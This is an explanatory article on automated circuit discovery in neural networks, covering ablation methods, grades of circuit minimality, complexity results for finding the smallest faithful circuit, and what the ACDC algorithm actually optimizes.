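# What Heuristic Circuit-Discovery Methods Optimize, and How That Compares with Finding the Smallest Faithful Circuit

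## What is a circuit, and which circuit would be the best one?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It aims to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that can each reproduce, by themselves, one of the network's behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers first found circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on single components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), using an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Edge attribution patching and sparse feature circuits are two other automated methods.

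All three are heuristics. They run fast and often return something useful, but without proof of how good the result is. To judge them, we need to define the ideal result. Most of the literature defines it as the smallest circuit that still behaves like the full network. This definition needs to be made precise, because "circuit", "behaves like" and even "smallest" can each mean several things.

### The computational graph

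A computational graph represents a network as a set of components and a set of edges, where each edge carries the output of one component to the input of another. The usual test case is GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. It has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. All these components add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and each takes the total so far as its input. Component i therefore computes

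y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedding of the input text and the other terms are the outputs of the components before it. Since the input is a plain sum, it splits into separate terms, and each term can count as an edge. The edge j → i is the contribution of component j to the input of component i, even if ten layers lie between them.

The analyst chooses how fine the graph is. The nodes can be heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a separate copy of every head for each position in the text. Conmy and colleagues mostly use heads and MLPs, and give each head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

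Under this convention, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, a figure Conmy and colleagues give as 32,000. A head in layer l, counting from 0, has 1 + 13l possible sources: the embedding, 12 heads from each earlier layer and one MLP from each earlier layer. With three inputs per head, the 144 heads receive 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also receive input from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157. Most of the edges (28,512) run from one head to another, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) arrives at the same number of candidate head-to-head edges.

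Every edge is either in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Knowing the size in advance would not help much. On a task about completing years, ACDC returned a circuit of 68 edges, and GPT-2 Small has about 10^210 sets of 68 edges. The space is larger still if the graph has a separate node for each position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 593,000 edges on average in such a graph for GPT-2 Small on one version of a name-completion task, and 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

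### Ablation, and what it means to run a circuit

To test whether the network needs an edge, researchers ablate it by replacing the value it carries from component j to component i, which many papers call patching. Component j still sends its true output everywhere else. Three substitutes are common. Zero ablation uses 0, which drops the term from the sum. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset. The third substitute is the activation's value on a corrupted input x′. For example, GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01, so any later year is a sensible completion. The substitute therefore comes from a text that has the same structure but lacks the information the task depends on.

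Each substitute has drawbacks. Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted inputs, citing an argument that zeros and averages push the network into states that real inputs do not produce. But corrupted inputs require constructing a suitable x′ for every x, and because the two share most of their words, some information about x remains.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they replace each activation with the constant that does the least harm on the task, found by gradient descent. On the name-completion task, the loss under this optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss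 under mean ablation. If their interpretation is right, most of a typical component's measured importance under the two older methods is an artefact of the substituted value. However, the constants are fitted to the task, which may make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Researchers have not settled on one form of ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) substitutes activations from resampled inputs.

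A circuit C is a subset of the graph's components or edges, and running the circuit means running the whole network with everything outside C ablated. With corrupted inputs, component i then computes

y_i = f_i(sum of y_j over the edges j → i in C + sum of y′_j over the edges j → i outside C),

where y′_j is the output of component j on the corrupted input. Nothing physically leaves the network; the edges outside the circuit go on carrying values, only uninformative ones.

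It remains to measure how well the circuit behaves like the network. A common choice is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when circuit and network assign every possible next word the same probability. Averaged over a set of inputs, it gives a loss L(C). A circuit is faithful if L(C) ≤ ε for some tolerance ε that the researcher picks. The comparison is with the network's own output, right or wrong, so a faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes as well. (Researchers also use several other faithfulness scores, which matter later.)

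### Two forms of the problem

The full network is a faithful circuit of itself, with a loss of zero, but it is useless as an explanation, which is the basic reason for wanting small circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. According to Conmy and colleagues, a circuit with few edges and a low divergence is also less likely to contain components that play no part in the behaviour. For Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, the smallest circuit is the shortest description of how the network produces a behaviour. They also suggest using circuits with no unnecessary neurons for control, because disabling any one neuron in such a circuit breaks the circuit's behaviour.

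Small size and low loss pull against each other, and researchers fix one and optimize the other. The first form asks for the fewest elements at an acceptable loss:

minimize |C| subject to L(C) ≤ ε.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) writes the problem this way, with a minimum score for preserved behaviour in place of a maximum loss. The solution is the smallest faithful circuit. The second form asks for the lowest loss within a size budget:

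minimize L(C) subject to |C| ≤ k.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use this version and express the budget as a sparsity, the share of edges left out. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so a required sparsity of 99% means k = 324.

The two forms are about equally hard, because a solver for one could be used to solve the other. Suppose a program could find the lowest loss for any budget k. Since that loss never rises as k grows, a binary search could find the smallest k at which it drops to ε, which would take about 15 runs for GPT-2 Small. Li and Janson use a third form, which suits gradient descent, in which they minimize the loss plus a penalty for size. If the penalty is proportional to the number of edges, any optimum of this third form is also an optimum of the second form for some budget, but some circuits that are optimal for their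 budget are not optimal at any setting of the penalty.

None of these formulas defines a single best circuit for "GPT-2 Small doing name completion", because changing any of the graph, the inputs, the ablation or the tolerance can change which circuit is best.

A circuit's measured loss depends heavily on the type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best circuits that Li and Janson found for name completion had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than under corrupted inputs, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The loss under resampling was therefore more than five times the loss under corrupted inputs, for circuits of the same size in the same network on the same task. These are the best circuits their search found, so the true optima may differ by other amounts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the circuit that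 earlier researchers had found by hand for this task. The original work had ablated whole nodes, and the score changed when the experimenters ablated edges instead. It also changed with the type of ablation, and it rose with the number of prompts averaged in mean ablation. The paper concludes that a different procedure might have led the original researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different account of the algorithm. Some recent work starts from this position, such as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which measures the effect of fixed sets of heads under three interventions and does not assume that one circuit holds for all of them.

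Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global ones, which match it on every possible input. Nearly all work on language models looks for local circuits. The tolerance is the most arbitrary of the four choices, so *LAWFUL* (2026) reports a family of circuits for seven thresholds, from 0.3 to 0.9 of the behaviour recovered. Its search builds each circuit from the previous one, but the smallest circuits at two different tolerances need not share any edges.

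### Four grades of minimality

Even with all four choices fixed, papers use "minimal" for quite different properties. Hadad and colleagues arrange these in four grades and illustrate them with a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

v1 = x2, v2 = x1, v3 = x1, v4 = x1⊕x2, v5 = x1⊕x2, v6 = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. Equal terms therefore cancel in pairs, and a 0 changes nothing. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1⊕x2, leaving x2. Removing a node means setting it to 0, and a circuit is faithful only if its output equals x2 on all four possible inputs.

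A quasi-minimal circuit is a faithful circuit with at least one element whose removal breaks faithfulness. The paper's example is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which computes x2. Removing v1 breaks faithfulness because the other elements cancel to 0. Hadad and colleagues add that the circuit meets none of the stricter definitions, but this appears to be a slip. Removing either v2 or v3 makes the circuit compute x1⊕x2, and removing either v4 or v5 makes it compute x1. Every single removal therefore breaks faithfulness, so the circuit also meets the next stricter definition. A clearer example is {v1, v6}, where removing v1 leaves 0 but removing v6 keeps the circuit faithful.

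A faithful circuit is locally minimal if removing any single element makes it unfaithful. For example, {v1, v2, v3} computes x2⊕x1⊕x1 = x2. Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing v2 or v3 leaves x1⊕x2, so no single node can be removed. But v2 and v3 only cancel each other, so removing both leaves v1, which is x2. A test that removes one node at a time cannot detect such a pair.

In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any non-empty set of elements, whatever its size, makes the circuit unfaithful. {v2, v4} is an example. It computes x1⊕(x1⊕x2) = x2, but none of its proper subsets is faithful, since {v2} gives x1, {v4} gives x1⊕x2, and the empty circuit gives 0. The network also contains a smaller faithful circuit made of a different node, {v1}, which computes x2 on its own. Only the empty circuit is smaller, and it is unfaithful, so {v1} is the smallest faithful circuit, or the "cardinally minimal"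 one in the paper's terminology.

The toy network has 64 subsets of nodes, and 16 of them are faithful. Going through these gives the following counts.

| Grade | What has to break faithfulness | Circuits that qualify | Size of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one single removal | 16 | 6 |
| Locally minimal | every single removal | 8 | 5 |
| Subset-minimal | every removal of one or more elements | 5 | 2 |
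| Smallest | (no faithful circuit has fewer elements) | 1 | 1 |

Every faithful circuit here is quasi-minimal, including the full network, so the lowest grade rules out none of them. The second grade still allows a circuit five times the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A search that starts from the full network and removes one node at a time, keeping the circuit faithful at each step, ends at this larger circuit. It can remove v6, but after that, removing any other single node would make the circuit unfaithful.

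A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal because adding a node can destroy faithfulness. {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not, but {v1, v2, v3} is faithful again. If adding elements never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property called monotonic faithfulness, the two kinds of minimality would be equivalent. Whenever a group of elements could be removed, a single element of that group could be removed on its own, since putting the others back would keep the circuit faithful.

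The smallest faithful circuit in the toy network also depends on the ablation and the inputs. If removed nodes take the value 1 instead of 0, the five nodes removed from {v1} XOR to 1, so the circuit outputs the opposite of x2 and is no longer faithful. Five two-node circuits, including {v2, v4} and {v1, v6}, are then the smallest faithful ones. If removed nodes still take the value 0 but we test only on inputs with x1 = 0, v4 and v5 both equal x2, and three circuits tie for the smallest faithful circuit.

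Papers often call a circuit "minimal" without saying which grade of minimality they mean. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit minimal if no proper subset of its neurons has the same property, and reserve "minimum" for the smallest. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) calls a circuit minimal if patching each component in turn lowers performance by a set amount. This tests only single removals, so it corresponds to local minimality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists minimality as a quality measure and reports it as the fraction of edges kept, without claiming that no smaller circuit is possible. *LAWFUL* is more explicit than most. Its search prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result, and the paper states that no single further component can be removed but that this falls short of subset-minimality.

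### Hard problems, heuristics and approximation algorithms

Trying every subset is feasible for a graph of six nodes, but not for much larger ones. Each additional edge doubles the number of subsets, so checking a graph of only 100 edges would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second. A problem with many candidates can still be easy to solve. A navigation system quickly finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes between two cities because its algorithm can skip nearly all of them. NP-hardness is strong evidence that no similarly fast algorithm exists for finding the smallest circuit.

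Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it took to find. One example is whether a network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input, since checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Researchers have identified many NP-hard problems since the 1970s but have found no efficient algorithm for any of them. Most believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several versions of circuit finding are NP-hard. This is a worst-case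 result. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, then no efficient method can solve these versions correctly for every network, but some networks may be easier.

When a problem is NP-hard, one can settle for a solution that may not be optimal. An approximation algorithm is proven to return a solution within a stated distance of the optimum on every instance. If the smallest faithful circuit had 50 edges, an algorithm with an additive guarantee of 10 would return a faithful circuit with at most 60 edges, and one with a multiplicative guarantee of 2 would return one with at most 100.

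One can prove such a bound without knowing the optimum, as the textbook problem of vertex cover shows. Suppose a town wants to put street lamps at as few corners as possible, with a lamp at one or both ends of every street. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard. The town can instead pick any street with no lamp at either end, put lamps at both ends, and repeat until no such street is left. The streets it picks share no corners, so any solution needs at least one separate lamp for each of them. This method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the smallest possible number.

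A heuristic has no such argument. It follows a rule that seems sensible, such as removing whatever appears to matter least, and the evidence for it comes from trials on cases where someone can judge the result. It may well do better in practice than an algorithm with a weak guarantee, and on a given task ACDC or edge attribution patching may return the smallest faithful circuit. But we couldn't tell from the run whether the circuit was the smallest or twice as large as necessary.

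## Which circuit-finding problems have been proven hard?

Adolfi and colleagues proved their hardness results for a standalone multi-layer perceptron, which is simpler than a language model. They took the mathematical model from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which studies the related question of how hard it is to explain a network's decision by its input features. In this model, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons in the last layer instead output 1 if their total passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A circuit is a subset of the neurons together with the connections among them, so leaving a neuron out amounts to zero ablation.

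### Two formal problems

The basic problem is called *bounded local sufficient circuit*:

Given a perceptron M, an input x and a whole number u ≤ |M|, the problem is to find a circuit C with |C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists.

Here |M| and |C| are the numbers of neurons in M and C. A sufficient circuit is a circuit that is faithful with zero tolerance, in this case on a single known input. Solving the problem for smaller and smaller u gives the smallest such circuit.

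*Bounded local circuit patching* replaces activations with their values on another input:

Given a perceptron M, a whole number k, an input y and a set X of inputs, the problem is to find a set C of at most k neurons such that M\*(x) = M(y) for every x in X, or to report that none exists.

M\* is the network run on x with the neurons in C set to their activations on y. If y is the original prompt and X contains the corrupted ones, the task is to find a few neurons that restore the original answer when they are set to their original activations.

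Both problems are NP-complete, meaning they are both in NP and NP-hard. Membership in NP is easy to show, but proving NP-hardness takes more work.

### Turning a graph into a network

Researchers usually prove a problem NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure that converts every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem could then be used to solve the old one quickly too. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues start from the clique problem, which is deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another.

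Take a graph with four points, A, B, C and D, and four lines, AB, AC, BC and CD. We want to know whether it contains a clique of three points, that is, a triangle. The recipe builds a network of ten neurons in four layers:

1. one input neuron, which receives x = 1 and outputs 1;
2. one neuron for each point, which passes the 1 on;
3. one neuron for each line, which adds the outputs of its two end points and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both end points are active (1 + 1 − 1) and 0 if either is missing;
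4. one output neuron, which adds the outputs of the line neurons, has a bias of −2, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

In the full network, all four line neurons are active, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, and the output is 1. With u = 8, the task is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs 1.

Such a circuit needs at least three active line neurons, because two would give a total of 0. With the input and output neurons, that makes five, which leaves room for three point neurons. A line neuron is active only if both its end points are in the circuit, so the three lines must connect just three points, forming a triangle. The points A, B and C with the lines AB, AC and BC meet the condition and give a circuit of exactly eight neurons. Choosing AC, BC and CD instead would involve all four points and take nine neurons.

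If we delete the line AB from the graph, the triangle disappears. The new network has nine neurons and still outputs 1, but only if all nine are kept, so the answer for u = 8 changes to "none". In general, the output neuron has a bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1) and the limit is u = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2. (If the output neuron gives 1 at a total of exactly zero, as in the definition by Barceló and colleagues, the bias has to be lower by one.) The network has two more neurons than the graph has points and lines combined, so the translation is quick. An efficient algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques efficiently, and finding cliques is one of the classic NP-hard problems.

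### One input, every input, and counting

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a global sufficient circuit within a size limit is complete for Σp2, a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. Barceló and colleagues describe Σp2 as the problems that would be in NP if we had an oracle that answered any NP question in one step. The extra difficulty arises because checking a candidate circuit requires a second search, for an input on which it disagrees with the network. Testing a circuit on one known input takes a single run, but a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10^30 possible inputs, and the circuit fails if it disagrees with the network on any of them.

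Because the local problem is in NP, one can translate it efficiently into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The global problem has no such efficient translation unless the two classes are equal. SAT is also NP-complete, but existing solvers work reasonably well on many real instances. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers for local circuits, although they do not try one.

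They also think the gap between local and global problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set and then fails elsewhere. The theorem is consistent with such cases but is hardly needed to explain them, since passing a finite test never guaranteed anything about other inputs. It does add that closing the gap would require a great deal of computation in the worst case.

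*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input features can be removed from a fixed system without changing its decisions. In one case, a digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. But over all 4^16 possible images, about 4.3 billion, the smallest set that preserves every prediction has 15 blocks.

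Knowing how many sufficient circuits exist would be useful, because a heuristic is more likely to find a good one if there are many. Counting the local ones is #P-complete, and counting the global ones is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem instead of deciding whether one exists. Researchers believe #P-complete problems are harder even than those in Σp2.

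The table lists the main results of Adolfi and colleagues.

| What the search has to return | Known inputs (local) | Every input (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Number of sufficient circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| At most k neurons to patch | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
| At most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
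| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Quasi-minimal set of neurons to patch | polynomial time | open |

### Shallow networks and small circuits

A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show which features of an instance make it hard. If the difficulty came only from very deep networks, for example, we could still find circuits efficiently in shallow ones. Parameterized complexity theory studies this question. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where n is the size of the instance, k is the quantity we hope to keep small, c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Any faster-than-polynomial growth in the running time then depends only on k.

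Suppose we are looking for a circuit of k neurons in a network of n neurons. If k is 10 and n is 10,000, there are about 3 × 10^33 sets of neurons to consider, far too many to try. An algorithm that took 2^k·n steps would need only about ten million. Researchers believe that problems hard for the classes W[1] or W[2] have no algorithm of this kind.

The local and global sufficient-circuit problems are both W[1]-hard, as the network in the example shows. However large the graph, the network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. The circuit size and the largest bias depend only on the clique size. Limiting any or all of these quantities therefore doesn't make either problem tractable. Patching is W[2]-hard by a similar argument, in which the limited quantities include the size of the patched set.

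This result goes against a hope one might draw from Barceló and colleagues, who found theoretical evidence that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. It does not contradict their evidence, which compares degrees of hardness for questions about input features. Adolfi and colleagues show that even with a single hidden layer, finding the fewest input features that fix a decision is NP-hard.

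Finding sufficient circuits becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons in the network, or its depth and width together. This doesn't help in practice, because the algorithm tries every subset of neurons.

### Which approximations the proofs exclude

An NP-hard problem can still have a good approximation algorithm, as the street-lamp problem does. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation and report that, under standard conjectures, none is possible for the smallest sufficient circuit or the smallest set to patch. These results are easy to overstate.

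The main proof for sufficient circuits rules out a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a family of efficient algorithms, one for each level of precision. With such a scheme, we could get as close to the size of the smallest circuit as we liked, say within 10% or 1%, but greater precision could take longer. Without one, there is some level of precision that no efficient algorithm can guarantee. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Vertex cover, the street-lamp problem, has an algorithm with that guarantee but no approximation scheme if P ≠ NP.

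The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest vertices in a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. It builds a network with one neuron for each vertex, two for each edge, an input neuron and an output neuron. A sufficient circuit has to keep the input and output neurons, both neurons for every edge, and the neuron for at least one endpoint of each edge. If the graph has E edges, the smallest circuit therefore has 2E + 2 neurons plus the number of vertices in the smallest cover. A polynomial-time algorithm that came arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit size would also come arbitrarily close to the smallest cover size, which is impossible if P ≠ NP, even for graphs with a fixed limit on the number of edges at each vertex.

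A proof using these networks could not rule out an efficient method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. If every corner lies on some street, there are at most 2E corners, so the full network has at most 4E + 2 neurons. That is less than twice the size of the smallest circuit, so returning the network unchanged would meet the guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues have no other theorem that excludes a constant factor for sufficient circuits, so their results do not rule out an efficient method with such a guarantee.

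The construction also depends on a rule that circuits be connected from end to end, so that every neuron in the circuit receives input from another neuron in it. Without this rule, some of the street neurons would output the right value from their biases alone, and the corner neurons would be unnecessary. Ordinary zero ablation leaves biases in place and doesn't impose this rule.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant additive error either, because it would give us the approximation scheme already ruled out. Suppose an efficient algorithm always came within ten neurons of the minimum size. If the smallest circuit had more than 1,000 neurons, the error would be below 1%. Otherwise, we could find the smallest circuit by trying every set of up to 1,000 neurons, which is impractical but takes polynomial time. Together, these methods would give us 1% precision, and changing the cutoff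 would give us any other precision.

The paper's overview mentions only additive error and approximation schemes, but its proofs for patching also rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor. The proofs start from the dominating set problem, which is to choose as few points of a graph as possible so that every point is either chosen or joined to a chosen one. In the graph with the triangle, C alone is enough because it is joined to A, B and D.

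The network for this problem has three hidden neurons for each point. The first copies the point's input, the second outputs 1 only if the first neurons of the point and all its neighbours are at 1, and the third reverses the second. The output neuron gives 1 only if all the third neurons are at 1, so the network outputs 0 when every input is 1, and 1 when every input is 0. Suppose the input is all ones, but C's first neuron is patched to 0, its value on the all-zeros input. Every point is C or a neighbour of C, so this single patch drops all four second neurons to 0 and restores the all-zeros output of 1.

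The smallest set to patch is exactly as large as the smallest dominating set, without the extra street neurons that weakened the other proof, so any approximation factor carries over unchanged. Earlier work showed that no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest dominating set within any constant factor, assuming that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set to patch that is at most twice, or even a hundred times, as large as necessary. The same holds for the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output.

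The remaining three kinds of approximation are probabilistic. The first is an algorithm that always runs fast and is wrong on only a small number of inputs. The second always runs fast and gives the right answer for each input with high probability. The third is always right and runs fast with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues exclude all three for their hard problems, with a proof sketch that relies on further conjectures about complexity classes. The result does not exclude a heuristic that is right most of the time. An algorithm that failed on a fixed share of networks, even 1%, would fail on a number that grows exponentially with their size, which is more than the first kind allows.

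### What can be found quickly, and what remains open

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues give a procedure that also identifies a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, the "breaking point". It is a binary search:

1. Put the neurons in any order, for example by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.
2. Consider the sequence of networks that results from removing them one after another. The full network gives the right output, and the network with everything removed does not.
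3. Test the network halfway between the last known success and the first known failure. If it gives the right output, it becomes the new success; otherwise it becomes the new failure.
4. Stop when success and failure are neighbours in the sequence. Return the successful circuit, and the one neuron by which they differ as the breaking point.

Because the sequence begins with a success and ends with a failure, the output must switch from right to wrong at least once. It may switch back and forth several times, but the search finds one such switch. For a network of a million neurons, the search takes about 20 tests.

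Suppose we run this search on the ten-neuron network with a removal order that begins with the line CD and continues with A, B, C and D. The network fails with five neurons removed and with two removed (CD and A), but succeeds with only CD removed. After these three tests, the search returns nine neurons, with A as the breaking point. The circuit still includes the neuron for D, which now does nothing. If the order had begun with CD and D, the search could have returned the smallest circuit, which has eight neurons. The quality of the result therefore depends on the removal order, which no theorem covers.

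The guarantee is weak. Removing the output neuron always breaks a network, so the full network counts as quasi-minimal, with the output neuron as its breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues still think quasi-minimality describes what ACDC is equipped to find. The same search works for patching, with neurons patched one after another instead of removed.

Checking whether the output on a given input stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed also becomes tractable if the neurons come from a small region of the network. A region of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can test them all.

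Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size, a problem that falls between finding a quasi-minimal circuit and finding the smallest one. They prove that *counting* such circuits is #P-complete, but counting can be hard even when finding one is easy. This is true of minimal vertex covers, which their proof starts from. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. To find a minimal one, start with all the vertices and remove them one at a time whenever the rest still touch every edge. This works because adding a vertex never spoils a cover. Adding a neuron can spoil a circuit, so the same method may stop before it reaches a subset-minimal circuit.

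Finding a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit is NP-hard. The paper lists the local version as NP-complete, which would require an efficient way to check that no group of neurons can be removed. It is not obvious that such a check exists, but the NP-hardness result does not depend on it. Other open questions are the complexity of the global versions of the quasi-minimal problems, the complexity of the global version of finding neurons that respond to a given concept, and how hard it is to approximate subset-minimal circuits.

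### From the theorems to practice

Circuit patching comes closest to what practitioners do, because it replaces activations with their values on another input and can require one set of neurons to work for many corrupted inputs. But it treats neurons outside the chosen set differently. ACDC and similar methods give everything outside the circuit corrupted activations, so the circuit has to contain the whole route from input to output. In the patching proof, neurons outside the set recompute their outputs, so a single neuron near the input could change the answer. The sufficient-circuit problem does require the whole route, but it uses zero ablation.

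The circuit elements also differ. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results bear on neuron-level circuit discovery in transformers, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). This is plausible for single neurons, although a full proof would have to account for attention, the residual stream and normalization. The argument does not extend to the commonly used graph of attention heads and MLPs, because the reductions encode a graph in the connections between individual neurons, and a method that treats each MLP as one node never chooses among those neurons. Proving hardness for edges between heads would need a separate construction.

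Practitioners also accept a small average loss, whereas the theorems require equal outputs. Allowing a small error does not make the problem easier on the networks used in the proofs. These networks output 0 or 1, so a circuit whose output must lie within 0.5 of the network's has to match it exactly. Simas proves a similar result about removing inputs. If the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one, the tolerant and exact versions of the problem have the same answers. Averaging over a dataset does not make the worst case easier either, since a dataset may consist of a single input.

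Adolfi and colleagues have no general theorem for outputs that vary continuously, such as next-word probabilities compared by KL divergence, and they list approximating the output as future work. Continuity sometimes makes a hard problem easy. Linear programming has efficient algorithms, but the version that allows only the values 0 and 1 is NP-complete. In circuit discovery, every element is still either in the circuit or out of it, even if the loss is continuous.

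The most serious objection is that these problem classes are too broad. They cover every possible network, including contrived ones, and contrived networks alone can make a problem NP-hard. For example, the weights of the network that encodes the triangle were chosen, rather than learned, so that finding a small circuit would mean finding a clique. Trained networks might never look like this. NP-hardness also describes how running time grows over an infinite family of networks, so it implies nothing about a single network such as GPT-2 Small.

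Adolfi and colleagues reply that we know too little about trained networks to assume anything helpful about them, and that worst-case analysis shows what is possible without such assumptions. They grant that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence comes largely from experiments in which heuristics returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, or gave results that varied between tasks. Poor heuristics could fail in these ways even on easy instances, so the failures do not settle whether the instances are hard.

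Redundancy is one kind of structure that would help, because a heuristic is more likely to find a circuit that produces a given behaviour if the network contains many of them. But these circuits are then competing explanations, and finding one gives no reason to prefer it to the rest.

Structure helps most when an algorithm can use it explicitly. Simas examined a digit classifier that is a decision tree, where each leaf gives one prediction for a whole box of possible images. He compared boxes instead of images, so he could establish the minimum of 15 blocks without checking all 4.3 billion inputs. Adolfi and colleagues identify no comparable structure in their theorems for circuits in trained transformers.

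## What does ACDC optimize, and what does a finished run guarantee?

ACDC starts from the full network and removes edges one at a time. Conmy and colleagues modelled it on how researchers had found circuits by hand, starting at the output and working back through the connections that mattered. A run needs a computational graph G, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ greater than zero.

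### One pass from output to input

Let H be the current circuit and L(H) its loss, here the average KL divergence under ablation with the corrupted prompts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set H to the full graph G, so that L(H) = 0.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node v and go through the edges that enter it, one by one.
4. For each edge w → v, compute L(H without w → v) − L(H). If the difference is below τ, remove the edge from H permanently. Otherwise keep it.
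5. After the last node, return H.

ACDC tests each edge exactly once, and never restores an edge it has removed or reconsiders one it has kept. For GPT-2 Small this means 32,491 tests, each of which runs the network on all the prompts. On the name-completion task, a run on a simpler graph without separate query, key and value inputs took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

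ACDC decides which of a component's outgoing edges to keep before it considers the incoming ones. If it has cut all the outgoing edges, the component can't affect the output, so removing its incoming edges doesn't change the loss, and ACDC removes them all too. It can remove whole branches of the network this way.

The edges entering a single node also need an order. Conmy and colleagues normally go from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, but the user can change this order.

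### The price of an edge

ACDC starts from the full network, which already has a KL divergence of zero, so it can't literally be minimizing the divergence, although Conmy and colleagues describe it that way. It also doesn't solve either of the two standard forms of the problem, because it has no tolerance ε for the total loss and no size budget k.

The closest thing to an objective is the sum

L(H) + τ|H|,

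where |H| is the number of edges. Removing an edge lowers the second term by τ and changes the first by the difference computed in step 4, so ACDC removes an edge exactly when this lowers the sum. Li and Janson minimize a penalized loss of this general kind by gradient descent. Conmy and colleagues state no such objective, and ACDC doesn't find its minimum. It makes one pass, taking each improvement it meets, and stops even if further removals would lower the sum again.

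At a threshold of τ = 0.01, ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it would raise the loss by at least 0.01. ACDC measures this increase in the circuit that remains when it tests the edge, and the increase may be quite different in the full network or in the finished circuit.

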